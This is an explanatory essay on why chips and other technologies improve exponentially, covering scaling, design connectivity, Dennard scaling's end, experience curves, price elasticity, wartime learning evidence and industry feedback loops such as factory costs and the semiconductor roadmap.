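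**Disks** are Kelly's best example outside chips. Magnetic storage has improved exponentially since 1956, nearly a decade before Moore's article, as engineers shrank the patch of material that holds each bit. Mark Kryder, then chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, told Kelly that the physics and manufacturing of disks had no direct relationship with those of transistors. Shrinking made fast growth possible, but the rate also depended a good deal on competition. It rose from about 25% a year while IBM dominated the market to more than 100% in the late 1990s, when IBM faced stronger competitors. Growth in disk density slowed markedly in the 2010s, as bits became so small that heat could disturb them.

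Solar panels contradict part of the thesis. Kelly wrote that their price was falling "but not exponentially". But Farmer's group found a thousandfold fall over seventy years, which is equivalent to halving every seven years, or falling about 9% a year. Kelly was writing after a shortage of refined silicon had kept panel prices high for several years, and prices fell by roughly 90% in the decade that followed.

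A solar panel can't improve by shrinking, because it needs enough area to catch sunlight. Manufacturers made the panels' silicon thinner, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* attributes most of the cost savings to larger factories and accumulated experience (the experience curve).

Kelly's thesis therefore fails to explain exponential growth, which is common among technologies that never shrink anything. It does better at explaining very fast growth over many decades. Solar power improved tenfold in one good decade, but its long-run average of 9% a year is far below the rate for chips.

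### How many parts must change together

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, propose that the rate of improvement depends on how many parts of a design an engineer has to change at once. This rival explanation does not require the parts to be small.

In their model, a technology consists of n components, each with a cost. A change to any component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

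1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the other components it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and all present costs are 0.1. If d = 1, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time. If d = 2, two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. If d = 3, three must add up to less than 0.3, which happens 0.45% of the time. Once the costs have fallen to 0.05, the three chances are 5%, 0.5% and about 0.06%. Halving the costs halves the chance of success when d = 1, but divides it by eight when d = 3.

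More generally, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), where c is the total cost and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component (γ = 1 in the example). A successful attempt cuts the cost by an amount proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives

dc/dt = −K × c^(γd + 1),

where t counts attempts and K is a constant. After many attempts, the solution approaches

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

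Connectivity therefore sets the exponent. With γ = 1 and d = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. With d = 3, doubling the attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a 21% reduction that is close to the 20% per doubling that studies of manufacturing often report. Making the product a thousand times cheaper takes about a thousand times as many attempts when d = 1, and a billion times as many when d = 3.

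The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the exponent. A chip with a billion transistors can improve as quickly as one with a thousand if changing one component affects few others.

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. McNerney and colleagues show that the component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and holds back the whole design. If there is only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly. If several components are equally hard to improve, their separate drops average out to steady progress. Something similar may happen in energy equipment, since *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that different parts of a clean-energy system can become cheaper by different mechanisms. How smooth progress looks also depends partly on how closely one examines it. *Punctuated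 Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) examined three-year windows for electronic products, each beginning with an advance at the technical frontier. In the average window, that first advance supplied 79% of the improvement.

In the model, costs fall by a constant percentage each year only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If attempts grow at a logarithmic rate of 30% a year, costs fall at a logarithmic rate of 30% a year when γd = 1 and 10% when γd = 3. Something outside the model, such as growing sales, has to supply the attempts.

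### Combining the two accounts

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put scaling and connectivity into one equation:

improvement rate = A × K / d.

Here K is the growth rate of a shared pool of usable ideas, d is again the number of components that a change affects, and A is the exponent that links performance to size. For a chip, calculations per second per unit volume rise with the cube of the reduction in length, so A is about 3. For a blast furnace, capacity grows with volume while cost grows roughly with surface area, so output per dollar is proportional to length and A is about 1. (The furnace improves by getting bigger, which the equation allows.)

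In Basnet and Magee's data, chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, for which A is also about 1. If scaling accounts for a factor of 3, fewer interactions would have to explain the remaining factor of 2.3. This is plausible, but they have no independent measurement of d for either technology, and they accept that two cases are too few for a test. In their model, the pool of ideas keeps growing only because they assume that inventors make more attempts as it gets larger.

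Basnet and Magee (2016) did test the other half of the equation, in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*. They searched the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies for six words that tend to mark unwanted interactions, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. Aircraft patents had the most such words, and CT scanner patents had the fewest.

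A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, so scaling or other factors could explain much of the rest. The count is also a crude measure, since a patent writer might use "overcome" for any sort of difficulty. Still, the correlation held up in random subsets of 14 technologies, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81.

Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney to explain why chips have fewer interactions than aircraft. In his account, a chip processes information at very low power, so designers can deliberately isolate one part from the next. Machines that carry a lot of power work efficiently only if their parts are matched to each other, and their side effects, such as heat and vibration, are powerful too. An aircraft also has to be light, so one part often does several jobs. Kelly's thesis and the connectivity model may therefore reflect much the same difference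 between handling information and handling power.

However, Dennard scaling doesn't fit the connectivity model well. Shrinking a transistor means changing its length, width, insulator, voltage and doping together, and the model implies that such a change should rarely succeed. It succeeded because the scaling recipe told engineers in advance how much to change each quantity. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than their random search, and chips may be the best example. Many connections slow a technology's improvement mainly when nobody knows how to coordinate the changes.

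### How Dennard scaling ended

The recipe requires lower voltages in each generation, including a lower threshold voltage for turning the transistor on. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and this leakage depends exponentially on voltage. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that the steepness of that relationship depends on temperature and doesn't change with size.

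Suppose every 0.1 volt below the threshold cuts the current tenfold, which is fairly typical. With a threshold of 2 volts, as in Dennard's larger transistor, leakage is negligible. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, the current when the switch is off is still 10,000 times smaller than at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, it is only 100 times smaller, and a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors wastes a lot of power even when idle. Cooling the chip would reduce the leakage, but phones and office computers have to work at room temperature.

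In the mid-2000s, supply voltages were around one volt, and manufacturers could no longer lower them much. A table from the University of Notre Dame shows what happens when dimensions shrink by a factor of k at a fixed voltage. If designers use all the extra speed available, the power used by each logic gate (a small group of transistors) rises by a factor of k instead of falling by k². With k² times as many gates in the same area, heat per unit area rises by k³, or 2.7 times in a single generation. Even if designers keep the clock speed constant, heat per unit area rises by 1.4 times, because the energy of each switching operation falls by only k.

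Designers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip. According to Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, each new generation before 2005 doubled performance, with a gain of about 40% from higher clock speeds and another 41% from using the extra transistors to build a better processor. After 2005, the gain from clock speeds almost disappeared.

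Extra cores are a poorer substitute, because they help only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Graphics is an exception, since a picture splits into thousands of nearly independent calculations. Heat also limits how much of a chip can run at once, so designers now fill some of the area with specialized circuits that stay off until a task needs them.

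The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have continued for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would have overheated. This seems right for the period before 2005. But transistor counts kept rising for years after Dennard scaling failed, so it can't have been necessary for every doubling. After 2005, chips could no longer become both denser and faster without producing more heat.

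### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still getting denser, but more slowly. Zhang estimated in 2022 that density was taking more than three years to double, compared with two under Moore's law. He fits the record with a curve whose percentage growth rate gradually declines, which would mean progress is no longer exponential. It is still fast by the standards of most industries.

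The newest manufacturing processes show the same trend. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips at the end of 2025, about three years after its first "3-nanometre" ones. These names are only labels, and transistors on the chips actually repeat at intervals of tens of nanometres. TSMC advertises about 15% higher density for a typical mix of circuits and 25 to 30% lower power at the same speed. Logic circuits have shrunk more than that average, while the memory cells on processors have hardly shrunk in some recent generations.

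Cost per transistor has probably stopped, or nearly stopped, falling at the leading edge. With 15% more transistors on a wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips), each one becomes cheaper only if the wafer's price rises by less than 15%. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and press reports of the increase from the previous process range from about 10% to 50%. The lower figure would make a transistor about 4% cheaper, and the higher one would make it 30% more expensive. Either would be a sharp break from the decades when cost per transistor halved every couple of years.

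Transistor counts alone don't show this slowdown. Zhang warns that some of the growth in counts comes from putting several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor, for example, reaches 208 billion transistors by joining two very large chips. This is useful to customers, but two chips need about twice the silicon and produce about twice the heat, whereas shrinking transistors once made it possible to add more of them without a proportional increase in either.

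### Does the property have to be physical?

Shrinking a transistor is a physical change, but it was so valuable partly because of the logical fact that a small bit carries as much information as a large one. Basnet and Magee's equation requires a quantity that designers can keep changing and that has a known relationship to performance. They remark that for software the "physics" is the mathematics behind the program.

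So software could also have an exploitable property, but its record of improvement is much less regular. Zhang cites a survey of algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem) in which nearly half had never improved, while 14% had improved faster than Moore's law. A better algorithm can bring a huge gain in one step, but there may be no way to repeat that step. Programmers have had no equivalent of the chipmakers' method of repeatedly multiplying every length by 0.7.

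Exponential growth can also come from several sources combined. Denning (2017) describes doubling at the system level, where designers combine better chips with more parallelism, faster memory and better compilers (programs that translate code for the machine). Such a mixture can hide the end of any one source for a while, but it is harder to extrapolate than a single scaling rule because each component has its own limit.

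### Could anyone have recognized it in advance?

Several people recognized the benefits of shrinking chips early on. The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had tested model aircraft in wind tunnels, argued at a conference in 1960 that circuits might improve as they got smaller. According to Kelly, Moore was in the audience. The Computer History Museum's *1974* reports that Thomas Stanley of RCA published an analysis of transistor scaling in 1962, when the best chips had fewer than a dozen components. In 1967, Moore asked the Caltech engineer Carver Mead how far miniaturization could go, and Mead worked out that a chip's efficiency would rise with the cube of the reduction in size. Dennard (1981) recalled that his group began its work in 1970 to take advantage of expected improvements in lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. The group had a theory and had successfully tested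 a fivefold reduction in size while nearly all the growth was still to come.

These people could explain why the next reduction in transistor size would help, and they could build a small transistor to check. Extrapolating a trend without such a reason was much less accurate. In 1975 Moore extended the trend in silicon wafer size as a joke and got a diameter of almost two metres by 2000, when the actual figure was 300 millimetres.

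How long the property would last was much harder to predict. The number of steps available depends on the distance between present practice and the physical limit. Going from 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres takes about twenty reductions of 30%. People knew that atoms set a limit, but not which obstacle would come first. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and made the same prediction in 1988. Moore expected it to end at 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. The 1974 paper had already identified the leakage that ended Dennard scaling three decades later, but the immediate problem it described was in memory chips.

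This history also involves some hindsight, because people remember the scaling arguments that worked. A fair test would measure scaling exponents and connectivity for a range of young technologies, publish the predicted rates of improvement, and later compare them with the actual rates. Basnet and Magee think that reliable exponents for at least ten technologies would be enough to test their scaling prediction. McNerney and colleagues suggest measuring connectivity from the dependency charts that engineers already draw for complex products. Their other parameter, γ, is hard to measure separately, so even a complete chart would show how a technology's rate is likely to rank against others more reliably than it would show the rate itself.

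## Demand for chips, and whether it causes improvement

Shrinking transistors let chipmakers roughly halve the price of computing power every couple of years. If customers had kept buying the same amount, the industry's revenue would have halved just as often, while each new generation of chips cost more to develop. Revenue didn't fall this way because lower prices led customers to buy far more. It is harder to tell whether this demand also made chips improve, because the improvement could equally have caused the demand.

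### When a lower price brings in more money

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price P, the quantity bought is proportional to P^(−ε). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

P × P^(−ε) = P^(1−ε).

Revenue therefore grows as the price falls if ε is above one, and shrinks if ε is below one. For a price cut of 30%:

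| | ε = 1.5 | ε = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity bought | up 71% | up 33% |
| Revenue | up 20% | down 7% |
| Revenue after ten such cuts | about 6 times as high | about half |

Price cuts of this size were normal for chips. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, a column that cites the US producer price index, reports that prices of chips for personal computers fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year after that. Demand for food is the classic example of low elasticity. People don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so better harvests have often left farmers with less money.

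The formula assumes that only price affects demand, but a growing population or a new use for the product can also raise sales. With an elasticity of 0.8 and prices falling 30% a year, demand would have to grow a little over 7% a year for other reasons to keep revenue steady.

Estimates of how much computers are worth to their users imply a rough elasticity of demand. *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, 1994) estimated that spending on information technology created about three times as much value for American consumers as its producers received. If elasticity (ε) is constant and above one, the net benefit to buyers equals their spending divided by (ε − 1). A net benefit of three times spending then implies an elasticity of 1.33. If the threefold value includes the purchase price, the net benefit is twice spending and the elasticity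 is 1.5.

Either figure would be enough for revenue to grow, but both depend on the assumption that elasticity stays constant even at prices so high that there is no data. Greenwood and Kopecky, in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, use a model in which households buy no computer at all above a certain price. Demand in such a model is extremely elastic just below that price, because the first sales are a huge percentage increase on almost nothing. It usually becomes less elastic as the price drops further and most households already have a computer.

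Worldwide chip sales rose from about $20 billion in 1985 to about $200 billion in 2000, or 16% a year, while prices fell steeply. By 2004, however, sales were only slightly higher than in 2000, despite price falls of 48% a year. The collapse of the dot-com boom explains some of this, but the elasticity of demand was clearly not well above one in every year.

### Who bought each generation

Demand for chips grew for decades largely because lower prices and better performance attracted new kinds of buyers. Each group wanted something that existing products could not do.

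In the early 1960s, the builders of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed guidance computers that were light and would survive a launch. A computer made of separate transistors had thousands of soldered connections, any of which could fail. A chip replaced many of these with connections inside a single piece of silicon, so the American government was willing to pay about $50 per chip. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2. The military bought nearly all the chips made in 1962, but less than 40% of those made in 1968.

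Makers of mainframes (large computers shared by a whole organization) wanted faster circuits and cheaper memory. Their machines stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, which workers threaded onto wires, often by hand. Memory chips began to replace the rings around 1970. Companies could then afford to keep more data in fast memory and let more people use a machine at once.

But a mainframe still cost far too much for one person. The microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip, made personal computers possible. An accountant could now test several budgets in a spreadsheet at her own desk without waiting for a turn on the company's computer. Later programs with windows and graphics ran badly on early personal computers, so people replaced machines that still worked. Schaller observes that customers came to expect a continuous stream of faster, better and cheaper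 products.

Phone buyers wanted a computer that would run all day in a pocket. An early smartphone's battery held about 5 watt-hours, which a 65-watt desktop processor would have used up in five minutes. Phone makers therefore valued low power consumption more than top speed. By the middle of the 2010s they were selling well over a billion smartphones a year, about five times the number of personal computers. (Gamers, meanwhile, paid for faster graphics, on chips that AI developers later bought.)

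These buyers cared about different things, including weight, reliability, the cost of memory and battery life. Smaller transistors helped with all of them, so the physical property behind Moore's law also helped create the demand that financed it. Creating that demand would have been much harder with a technology that improved in only one respect.

### How an experience curve becomes Moore's law

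In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b).

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost falls as Z grows. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.32.

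Wright's law doesn't mention time, whereas Moore's law, generalized to any technology, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two can be equivalent. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, Z = Z₀e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = c₁ × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt).

The cost now falls exponentially over time at the constant rate bg, as Moore's law requires.

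If the learning rate is 20% and output has always grown by 40% a year, cumulative production is always 3.5 times the latest year's output, so it also grows by 40% a year. Each year the cost is multiplied by 1.4^(−0.32), or about 0.90, so it falls by about 10% a year and halves roughly every six and a half years. Solar panels have a similar long-run record. Their price has fallen by about 9% a year, and analysts commonly report a 20% learning rate for them.

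Chips improved much faster than that. For the cost of a transistor to halve every two years at a 20% learning rate, the number of transistors made would have to almost triple every year. At the 28% learning rate that writers often quote for chips, it would have to double every year.

The two laws give different forecasts if sales stop growing. If output in the 40% example levels off, the cost under Wright's law falls by 8% in the first year after that but by only 2.4% in the tenth, because each year's production is a shrinking share of the accumulated total. Under Moore's law, the cost keeps falling by 10% a year regardless of sales. Steady exponential progress therefore requires growing demand only under Wright's law.

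### Which law forecasts better

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, used it to forecast later costs, and measured the errors, repeating this for every possible starting year.

| What cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
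| --- | --- |
| Cumulative production (Wright's law) | Best overall |
| Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar |
| Time (Moore's law) | Slightly worse over long periods |
| Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Cumulative and annual production | Worse over long periods |
| Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

Wright's law performed slightly better than the other formulas, but the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Sahal's result explains why the top two formulas were so close, since cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* reached a similar result with a different statistical method, finding that the two laws' forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and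 by a similar amount.

When time and cumulative production rise together, many mixtures of the two fit the past about equally well, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. This may explain why the formula with both failed. Annual production did almost as well as cumulative production, which suggests that economies of scale (savings from producing more at once) matter as well as experience. But few of the 62 technologies had ever had a large fall in output, which is when the formulas would differ most.

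### Does production lower costs, or do lower costs raise production?

Even with a good forecast, a government that wants cheaper batteries needs to know whether buying more of them would make them cheaper. An experience curve alone can't show this, because lower prices also increase sales.

Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, set out the problem in a two-equation model. Costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to the product's own sales, such as better materials from other industries. They also fall by b times the growth rate of cumulative production. Sales grow at a rate d for reasons other than price, plus ε times the rate at which the price falls. If the price equals the cost and everything grows exponentially, the solution is:

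rate of cost decline = (a + bd) / (1 − bε)

growth rate of production = (aε + d) / (1 − bε).

Suppose experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), but costs still fall by 10% a year. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and demand also grows by 15% a year for reasons unrelated to price, production grows by 30% a year (all these rates are logarithmic). A plot of cost against cumulative production would then show a perfect experience curve with a slope of one third, or a learning rate of 21%, even though experience did nothing to lower costs.

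If experience does reduce costs, the model contains a feedback loop in which lower costs raise sales, which add experience, which lowers costs again. With b = 0.32 and ε = 1.5, this feedback divides the rate of improvement by (1 − bε), which nearly doubles the rate but leaves it constant. The rate would keep rising only if bε were at least one, which with b = 0.32 requires an elasticity above 3. The elasticities inferred from Brynjolfsson's work are less than half that, so this feedback could make growth faster without making it accelerate.

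Separating cause from effect requires a case in which something other than price determined demand. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. Battles largely determined what the armed forces ordered, and speed of delivery mattered more than price. Production also surged, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience did not rise in step with time.

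Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the labor needed per vehicle kept falling. Current output can't explain the continued fall in labor, but accumulated experience or the passage of time could.

Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of data and estimated how much of the monthly change in cost came from experience and how much from a steady time trend. Converted into learning rates, their main results are:

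| Data | Average cost decline per month | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of decline due to the time trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 10 branches and totals of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. This is good evidence that demand can cause improvement. But the savings per doubling are well below the 20% typical of experience-curve studies, so a government that relied on an ordinary experience curve would probably expect too much from its purchases.

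The contract prices are the weakest evidence. The estimated effect of experience was not statistically significant once the model also included time, and it disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. The results for labor were much more robust. The split between experience and time also depends on how much the factories had made before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. Under other plausible assumptions, the time trend's share could rise to about 70%.

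The time trend may include some effects of demand. The war led the government to spend far more on research, and Lafond and colleagues lacked the monthly figures for individual products they needed to account for it. Necessity also mattered, since American aircraft plants already near full capacity met new orders by becoming more productive, for example by improving their methods and reducing absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly put it to use.

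### What production experience did for chips

Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas chipmakers replaced their designs every few years. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) examined seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. Within a generation, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Most of the learning consisted of reducing the share of faulty chips, which could be as high as 90% early in production and fall below 10% with experience.

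Making millions of one memory chip taught a company how to make that chip cheaply, but little of this experience carried over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found carryover in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak in both. Since Moore's law mainly describes moves from one generation to the next, demand must have supported it mostly in other ways, by paying for research and factories and giving firms a reason to invest.

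Irwin and Klenow also traced the popular 28% learning rate to its source. Economists took it from a 1983 government report, which relied on a magazine article and an earlier government study. That study calculated the figure from data in a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter by comparing average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. The 28% figure is therefore the kind of correlation that Nordhaus's model shows can be misleading, and it combines learning within each generation of chips with the switch to better ones.

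Even 20% may be too high, because *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in memory chips once it accounts for firms making several products at the same time. The evidence is also old. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a 2025 presentation, says there has been no rigorous work on the question since Irwin and Klenow's, although the industry has changed a great deal.

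### Denning and Lewis on chips, systems and users

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis give demand a larger role. They argue that computing could grow exponentially only because the chips, the complete systems built around them, and the communities that adopted those systems all grew exponentially together. If any of the three had lagged, it would have held back the others. A fast processor is little use if memory can't supply it with data, and manufacturers can't fund the next computer unless enough people buy the current one.

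There is strong evidence that whole computer systems improve through more than better chips. Denning and Lewis point out that supercomputers depend on at least eight other technologies. They also cite records showing that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that began before chips existed. Slides published by the Japanese industry association JEITA attribute 40 to 60% of the change in computer prices to chips, and 15 to 30% of the change in local network equipment prices, so the rest must have come from other sources.

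Users also need enough work for the extra computing power. The part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up, but extra processors can also handle more data. If the sequential part is a tenth of the original job and doesn't grow as the user adds data, a hundred processors can do about 90 times as much work as one in the same time. Denning and Lewis think that jobs that can grow this way, such as web searches and graphics, kept extra processors useful after clock speeds stopped rising.

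Denning and Lewis assume that each user persuades others at a constant rate until few non-users are left, so the number of users follows a logistic S-curve. They say firms avoid the slowdown by switching to a new technology as the old one approaches its limit. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, thought it was time to switch when a new technology did a job ten times better.

Almost any successful product spreads along such a curve, including refrigerators, so the curve can't explain why computing did better than other industries. It also shows the number of users, while chipmakers depend on revenue, which can keep growing after the number of users levels off if people replace their devices or pay more for each one. Smartphone sales, for instance, have been roughly flat since the mid-2010s, yet phone processors have kept improving. The industry needs enough spending to cover the rising cost of each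 generation of chips, and that is possible without exponential growth in users.

Jumping between technologies also sustains exponential growth only if replacements arrive often enough and improve performance enough. If each new technology had a limit ten times higher than the last, and a replacement arrived every ten years, overall performance would grow by about 26% a year. Later or smaller jumps would slow growth. Denning and Lewis therefore rely on the same premise about replacement as Kurzweil, and their argument has the same weakness.

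### Is computing unique?

Exponential growth also occurs outside information technology. Nagy and colleagues found that beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the general form of Moore's law, only more slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as exponential declines with random fluctuations, and their model predicted the size of forecast errors well. Denning and Lewis are therefore wrong about the shape of growth when they suggest that exponential growth is unique to information technology and its markets, as is Bill Gates, who made a similar claim when he said "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

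Denning and Lewis also make a narrower claim, that information technology may be the only field able to sustain exponential growth at all three levels. Solar power casts serious doubt on this, because it has had exponential growth in the component, the system and adoption for at least two decades. Solar panels have become exponentially cheaper, and so have complete solar plants, although the cost of installation has fallen more slowly than that of the panels. The world's installed solar capacity grew by nearly 40% a year between 2000 and 2020.

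Computing has kept improving for much longer than solar panels have, and at a much faster pace. Chip buyers also kept finding uses that had previously been impossible, while buyers of solar panels mostly want the same electricity for less money.

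## Feedback from one generation of chips to the next

In the chip industry, each new generation of chips helped to produce the next in three ways. Engineers designed the next chips on faster computers, sales of current chips paid for the next factory, and suppliers used a shared expectation about the pace of progress to plan what to have ready and when. The result was steady growth, and the amount of research it required explains why it did not accelerate.

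### Computers in the design of chips

Nobody could design a modern chip by hand. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the largest of its Core i7 processors had more than two billion by 2013. Drawing every transistor by hand would have taken nearly 900,000 times as much labor. Engineers instead use a kind of programming language to describe what the circuit should do. Software then works out the circuit, arranges it on the silicon and simulates it before the factory makes the chip.

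Faster computers don't necessarily bring the next chip sooner. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, the doubling time would go from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen. With computers from 2018, it might fall to seventeen. He assumed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its engineers, so computing power probably wasn't what held them back.

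Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and a commenter on the post thought he was badly wrong. The commenter argued that machines from 1998 could not simulate the newest designs, and that better simulation had made the latest manufacturing processes possible. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a cost that would still be small next to its income, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new processes might be a problem.

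The disagreement depends on what share of its income Intel spent on computing for design, a figure neither of them had. Ten years is about five doublings, so matching each new machine would take about 32 old ones. Intel could afford that if it spent 0.1% of its income on this computing, but at 3% the old machines would take nearly all of its income.

Both could also be partly right. A chip with twice as many transistors takes more computing to simulate, so much of the gain from each generation of computers goes into handling the complexity of the next. Computers could then be essential for sustaining the rate of improvement but do little to increase it.

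### Sales that pay for the next factory

The financial loop is easier to trace. A manufacturer sells chips, spends part of the revenue on research and a new factory, and uses the factory to make better chips for the next round of buyers. But each new factory costs more than the last. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. By 2015 a leading factory cost about $14 billion.

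Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Suppose transistor density doubles every two years and each new factory processes the same area of silicon. A factory built four years later makes four times as many transistors, so if it costs twice as much to build, the construction cost per transistor has halved. But the company now has to sell four times as many transistors, for at least twice as much money in total.

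Chip sales nearly kept pace with factory costs between 1985 and 2000, growing tenfold while Rock's law implies a 13-fold rise in costs. Sales growth then slowed. Worldwide sales of about $200 billion in 2000 equalled the price of some 80 leading factories, at roughly $2.5 billion each, but sales of about $335 billion in 2015 equalled the price of only 24.

Fewer companies could therefore afford to keep making the most advanced chips. A $14 billion factory that has to pay for itself in five years costs $2.8 billion a year before wages, materials or research. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced process of the day. By the early 2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, handed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2009, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018.

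This concentration helped keep the loop going. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so buyers of phones, graphics processors and servers can all help pay for the same factory. But only three companies are left, so further concentration can't pool much more demand.

The cost of a leading chip factory has risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Starting from $14 billion in 2015, the law would put the cost above $90 billion by 2026, but actual costs are more like $20 billion to $30 billion.

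### A schedule that suppliers shared

A new manufacturing process requires finer lithography machines, new masks (the stencils through which the machines shine light), new light-sensitive coatings, and instruments that can find smaller defects. Different companies supply these. A better coating earns nothing until lithography machines are fine enough to require it, and one late supplier can hold up all the others. If ten suppliers each have a 90% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten will be ready on time is only 35%.

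In the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published a roadmap to deal with this problem, setting out what each part of the process had to achieve and by when. In Kelly's essay on The Technium, the head of the chemical company Rohm and Haas describes how his industry learned from the roadmap what performance new materials needed, and when. The historian David Brock credits the roadmap with turning Moore's law from a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

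Competition made the schedule hard to ignore. Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, said that managers told a thousand researchers to double microprocessor performance within 18 months or lose their jobs. He said the aim was to keep up with rivals rather than leapfrog them.

Moore and Mead both think that belief sustains Moore's law. Mead calls the law a matter of "human belief", not physics, because people put effort only into what they think possible. Moore says that once companies recognized that a new process arrived every three years, they began to aim for two to get ahead of the competition. If each process doubles density, that change raised growth in density from 26% to 41% a year, a one-time increase in the growth rate.

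### How IBM changed the pace, and what Kelly objects

An expectation can also hold progress back. By Kelly's account, disk density grew slowly while IBM dominated the market because the company had set that pace. IBM owned the patents, and growth of 25% a year was enough for comfortable profits. In the early 1980s, competitors began selling smaller disks, which had lower densities but improved much faster. IBM responded in 1990 by setting a target of 60% a year. Its rivals increased their research and IBM did the same, which cut the time density took to double from about three years to less than one by the late 1990s.

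Kryder guessed that disk makers could double the rate of growth for less than double the research spending. But raising the target to 60% might well have failed without the more sensitive read head that IBM introduced in the early 1990s, which could detect much smaller magnetic patches.

Communications technology also began to improve faster. Larry Roberts, who led the design of the internet's forerunner, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months after deregulation. Optical fiber was in place by then, so competing companies had a new technology to work with.

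Kelly accepts that money and rules can alter the pace, but he denies that belief is the source of the growth. His best argument is that exponential growth began before anyone had plotted it, so people could not have been using the curve as a target. Disk density had been growing exponentially for about fifty years before anyone named the trend after Kryder. When Carlson first published his curves for DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that costs were falling exponentially.

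He also points out that processors doubled in power every 21 months while memory chips doubled in density every 16, although much the same investors and engineers funded and developed both. Belief alone would not obviously produce two different rates. His other examples, solar panels and Kurzweil's century-long curve, add little to the argument because they fit the data poorly.

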